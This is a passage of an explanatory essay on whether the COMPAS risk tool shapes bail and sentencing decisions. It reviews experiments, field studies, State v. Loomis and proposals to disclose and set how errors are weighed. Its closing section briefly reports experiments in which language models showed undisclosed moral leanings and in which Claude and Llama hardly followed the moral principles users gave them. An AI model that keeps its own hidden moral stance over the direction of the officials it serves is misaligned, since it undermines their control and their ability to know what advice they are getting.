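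The legislature could also do this without networks. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, if there are no fairness constraints, the best policy is a single cutoff on risk, set by the burden detention imposes. With the rebuilt deciles, counting each mistaken release as two needless detentions means detaining people in Broward County who score 6 or more. If the appendix's risks are right, that policy would produce about 360 needless detentions and 150 mistaken releases. The weighted total would be about 660, compared with 791 for the correction.

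## How to test whether judges follow the score and whether code acts as law

Engel, Linhardt and Schubert draw a political conclusion from their error counts. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A judge who acts on a COMPAS score strikes a particular balance between harmless defendants and future victims.
2. Judges do act on the score, without seeing what balance they are striking.
3. No legislature or court chose that balance.
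4. So a software company is making a decision that belongs to democratic institutions.

The error counts support only the claim about the balance. Data on scores and later charges can't show whether judges act on the score. Engel and colleagues write only that the prediction "has the potential to influence" the decision, unless the judge plainly disregards it. If judges mostly disregard the prediction, the hidden balance does little harm.

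### What "code is law" means

The phrase "code is law" comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates people much as law does. For example, copyright law may allow a reader to copy a page of an e-book, but the reader can't do so if the programmers left out the copy function. The reader has no way to disobey the programmers' rule, even though nobody voted on it.

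A judge can release a defendant who scores 10 on COMPAS and detain one who scores 1, so the software doesn't bind anyone the way code does in Lessig's examples. Engel and colleagues use "code is law" for a value judgement that is hidden in software and reaches the defendant through an official who is free to ignore it. They point out that the early debate was about private dealings, such as the design of negotiation platforms, whereas COMPAS affects constitutionally protected freedoms. The stakes are therefore higher than in Lessig's examples, but the software constrains decisions less, and how much less depends on the judge.

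### Whether advice changes people's minds

To measure how much a score influences a judge, one has to know what the same judge would have decided without it. Comparing judges' decisions with the scores would not reveal much, because a judge and a tool that both consider the criminal record will often agree anyway.

Engel and colleagues cite an experiment designed to test whether a computer program's prediction influences people's own predictions. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) showed 103 American laypeople, most of whom had served on a jury, short descriptions of 50 Broward County defendants. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then saw the program's prediction, were told that the program was right 68% of the time, and could change their answer.

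After seeing the program's advice, participants changed their prediction in 390 of 5,150 cases, or 7.6%. They switched to the program's answer in 340 of those cases and away from it in 50. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, but they would have done better by copying the program every time. Even before they saw the advice, 71.7% of their predictions matched the program's, so agreement is a poor measure of influence.

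Two thirds of the changes were towards predicting no new crime, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that the effect is biased in that direction. But their participants initially expected a new crime in 48% of cases, against about a third for the program, so in most disagreements the program's prediction was the more lenient one. Where the program predicted no new crime, its advice cut the number of disagreements from 1,149 to 939, or by 18%. Where it predicted a new crime, disagreements fell from 309 to 229, or by 26%. When participants disagreed with the program, the harsher advice was if anything more persuasive. Judges who start out more lenient than the program might therefore shift towards predicting new crimes.

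Participants in the experiment saw a yes-or-no prediction from a program that the researchers had built from ProPublica's data, not a decile score or the word "medium", which Engel and colleagues later objected to. They also had to answer before seeing the prediction, which probably made them more reluctant to change their answer. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose laypeople rather than judges, partly because judges differ in their experience with such tools, which would have made the comparison less clear.

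In two follow-up studies, with 20 people in each condition, the researchers tried to increase the influence of the program's advice. Telling participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended made no detectable difference, and neither did paying them for correct predictions. Only paying them to agree with the program had a detectable effect, roughly doubling how often they changed their answers.

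### What the Wisconsin warnings do

Courts have considered the danger that judges will trust COMPAS too much. In *State v. Loomis*, a defendant objected to the trial judge's use of a COMPAS risk assessment in sentencing him. He argued that he could not check a secret formula, that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) rejected all three arguments but limited how scores may be used. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

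These limits are looser than they sound. The trial judge had ruled out probation partly because the risk tools suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The Supreme Court let this stand because the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record also supported the sentence. The company, equivant, took the ruling as an endorsement and gave its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* the subtitle "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

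The court also required a written warning with every COMPAS assessment in a presentence report. The warning must say that the formula is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, that there are doubts about how the tool rates minority offenders, and that no validation study exists for Wisconsin. It does not have to say how many harmless people would score above a given cutoff.

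Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, again using fifty past cases. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* reports that the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Using plainer language or telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were made no difference. The result also held for people who saw the prediction before making any decision of their own, which answers one worry about the earlier experiment. Only a combination of feedback, payment for accuracy and strong graphical warnings clearly made people follow the advice less, and then they mostly rejected it when it was closer to the truth.

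That makes a disclaimer seem less likely to fix the problem. But Engel, Linhardt and Schubert want judges to be told how a cutoff balances jailing harmless people against releasing dangerous ones, and an overall accuracy rate doesn't show this. Two cutoffs can be equally accurate even though one leads judges to jail many more harmless people.

### What judges did

The most relevant field study of COMPAS is *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues. They collected more than ten thousand Broward County court records from before and after the county introduced COMPAS, and modelled judges' decisions about whether to include confinement in a sentence. After the introduction, judges were much less likely to confine people with low scores, and much more likely to confine people with high scores, than they had been to confine comparable people before. Overall, confinement fell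 for both black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because black defendants tended to have higher scores.

A before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes in Broward over the same period. Still, a general turn towards leniency would have lowered confinement for everybody, and confinement did not fall for people with high scores. The simplest explanation is that judges were using the scores. This is better evidence for the argument's claim about judges than the experiment Engel and colleagues cite. However, it concerns sentencing, where the judge is punishing someone already convicted, and it does not show that judges used the scores in the same way at bail hearings.

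A score's influence on judges may also fade. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a different sentencing tool in Virginia. Judges there gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but appeared to use the scores less over time.

Field evidence on bail comes from tools other than COMPAS, and these often include an explicit recommendation. In Kentucky, bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this difference to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shields judges from some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime, because they can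 point out that the official advice was to be lenient. COMPAS labels defendants without recommending release or detention, so it offers judges less of this protection, and the Kentucky figure may not apply to it.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the newest evidence, a randomised trial in four Utah counties. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates defendants on their age and eight facts about their criminal history. Each jurisdiction has its own framework for turning the ratings into a recommendation. In about half of the 9,855 cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the PSA and the recommendation before setting bail. In the rest, the researchers knew what the system would have recommended but the judge did not. The table shows how often judges released people without requiring cash bail, calculated from the shares that Imai and colleagues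 report.

| System's recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Anything stricter | 15% | 16% |

Seeing a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient, but seeing a strict one changed their decisions little. Yet even the judges who saw a recommendation to release without cash bail went against it 72% of the time. They decided from the case file, without a hearing, so they had heard nothing from the defendant that might explain this.

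Utah's judges resemble the laypeople in the 2019 experiment. Both groups were initially harsher than the tool, so it mostly made them more lenient. The case against COMPAS has a gap here, because Engel and colleagues compare the decisions of a judge who follows the score with what defendants later did, not with what the same judge would decide without it. If Broward County's judges would detain even more harmless people without COMPAS, following it would help defendants, no matter how lopsided its errors are.

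It is also not obvious that judges should resist the score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random.

### A direct test of COMPAS

Utah's design would work for COMPAS too. A county could randomly decide, for each defendant, whether the bail judge sees the decile score and label. If detention rates differ between the two groups, the score is influencing judges, and the direction of the difference would show whether it raises or lowers detention. For a third group, the judge could see the score together with the local reoffending rate and the number of needless detentions at each cutoff. If judges decide differently with this information, they had not already taken it into account. This comparison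 would test the claim that judges can't see the balance they are striking, which none of the experiments above does.

The choice of judges matters in such a trial, because results from a few volunteers in one courthouse could be misleading for the rest of the state. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on an earlier PSA trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to examine how biases in how judges respond would shift the estimated effect.

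Researchers can also test whether judges follow the score without running an experiment. COMPAS changes its label from "low" to "medium" at a fixed raw score within each norm group, so defendants just on either side of that line have almost the same risk but different labels. A jump in detention rates at the line would be good evidence that judges respond to the label. The test would need reliable records of each judge's decision and the norm group staff used, and ProPublica's data is weak on both.

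### Who chose the balance

The company's defence is that it leaves the cutoff to the user. This is partly right, because the company did not decide how to weigh the two errors against each other. But it did choose where "medium" and "high" begin, and to report a rank without the reoffending rate. It is more accurate to say that judges choose without knowing that rate than that COMPAS chooses for them. This is a weaker criticism than "code is law", but it is still serious when someone's freedom depends on the choice.

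Judges probably don't fill in the missing information correctly. The survey *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism prediction but accept even fewer errors* asked members of the public about COMPAS. Respondents imagined 100 offenders who really were at risk of reoffending. They estimated how many the program would miss, then gave the largest number of misses they would accept. Their estimates were too low, and they would accept even fewer errors. Judges have more experience than the public, but they seldom learn about needless detentions, because someone in jail has little chance to show they would not have reoffended.

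No legislature set how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime, though some have passed laws on risk assessment tools. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted in *Loomis* that Kentucky required judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing and that Ohio required its corrections department to select a single validated tool. In Wisconsin, the corrections department chose COMPAS in 2012. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* that California regulates the quality of prediction tools using measures of fairness between groups. These laws govern whether officials use a tool and how it treats different groups.

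Even before COMPAS, legislatures didn't specify how to balance defendants' liberty against public safety. They passed vague standards such as "clear and convincing evidence" and left the weighing to judges, who have the legal authority to do it. A judge working from intuition also strikes a balance that nobody has disclosed or voted on. The software adds scale, since one company's labels can affect thousands of cases in the same direction, whereas strict and lenient judges partly offset each other.

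The philosopher Pruss has a broader objection. She argues that using a risk algorithm changes how people think about punishment, by making it look like applying a formula to facts. Full disclosure of the errors would answer Engel and colleagues' complaint, but not hers. Her objection is strongest at sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court listed deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution among the purposes of a sentence, alongside keeping offenders away from the public, and called a risk score a "poor fit" for deciding how severe the sentence should be. The objection is weaker at bail hearings, where the law requires a prediction and a predictive tool therefore distorts the decision less.

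### Disclosing the balance and setting it

Engel and colleagues want legislators and constitutional courts to allow prediction software in the courtroom only once its trade-off between the two types of error is public. A legislature, or a court where the constitution permits, would then decide how to weigh the errors, and programmers would build that weighting into the software. Their retrained networks are meant to show that this is technically possible.

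Disclosure is the easier half because it doesn't require the company to give up its formula, which it guards closely. Nguyen and colleagues describe the strict confidentiality terms that the owners of COMPAS imposed on Rudin, who had earlier rebuilt ProPublica's data, when she served as an expert witness in *Flores v. Stanford*. Counting errors takes only scores and later outcomes, and a state could require any court that uses the tool to publish both.

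The PSA offers a partial model for setting the weight. Its ratings are calculated the same way everywhere, while the local framework that converts them into a recommendation is supposed to reflect local values. This separates the forecast from the value judgement, as Engel and colleagues ask. However, the printout that judges receive lists the ratings, the facts behind them and the recommendation, but not the errors that the recommendation implies, so a judge could remain unaware of those errors even where the jurisdiction has set the weight.

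People seem able to apply a given weight to each kind of error. In one of the 2019 follow-ups, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues fined participants £0.50 for wrongly predicting a new crime and £0.10 for missing one. Before seeing any advice, those participants were 6.8 percentage points less likely to predict a new crime than people without incentives. With the fines reversed, participants were 10.9 points more likely to predict one. The fines changed which mistakes participants made, as a weight should, but neither group became more accurate or relied more on the program. A legislature could therefore give its weight to judges directly, without building it into software.

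If Albright is right about the effect of recommendations, building it in would influence judges more. That is an advantage if the legislature has chosen well and a danger if it has chosen badly, because judges would have an official excuse for following its choice.

Any weight of this kind, which balances false positives against false negatives, assumes that detention always prevents the crime that the defendant would otherwise commit. Imai and colleagues object that a risk score predicts only what happens without an intervention. In their example of cash bail, some defendants would be rearrested whether or not the judge required it, and for others the requirement would itself lead to a rearrest. A table of scores and outcomes counts all of these people as ordinary errors or successes. To weigh the harms, a legislature would need to know what detention does to people, including after their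 release, and the Broward data can't show that.

### From risk scores to language models

Engel (2026) takes up a similar worry in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which asks how the legitimacy of government changes when officials use large language models to write and apply rules. He does not discuss COMPAS, and his verdict is milder than that of the 2024 article. Language models could make government more legitimate by helping it solve problems and enforce its rules evenly, or less legitimate by shifting power to the private companies that build them. He writes that the net effect depends on how governments use the technology.

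He warns that the models have moral leanings which their makers don't disclose, and he cites an experiment he ran with two colleagues. They gave four models three versions of the trolley problem, in which one can save five people by sacrificing one. All four models were more willing than human participants to pull a lever to divert the trolley. Claude was very hesitant to push someone off a bridge or sacrifice one patient for five others, while the other three were willing. An official who asked for help with a policy that trades some people's safety against others' might get different advice depending on which company's model the office had bought.

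The remedy from the 2024 article is harder to apply to language models. Anyone with scores and outcomes can count COMPAS's errors, and a court can move the cutoff. A language model has no cutoff, and Engel thinks experiments are the only practical way to find out its tendencies. He and his colleagues also told the models which moral principles to follow. Gemini adapted readily and Mistral to some extent, but it was hard to get Claude to decide on utilitarian grounds, and Llama hardly changed its answers.
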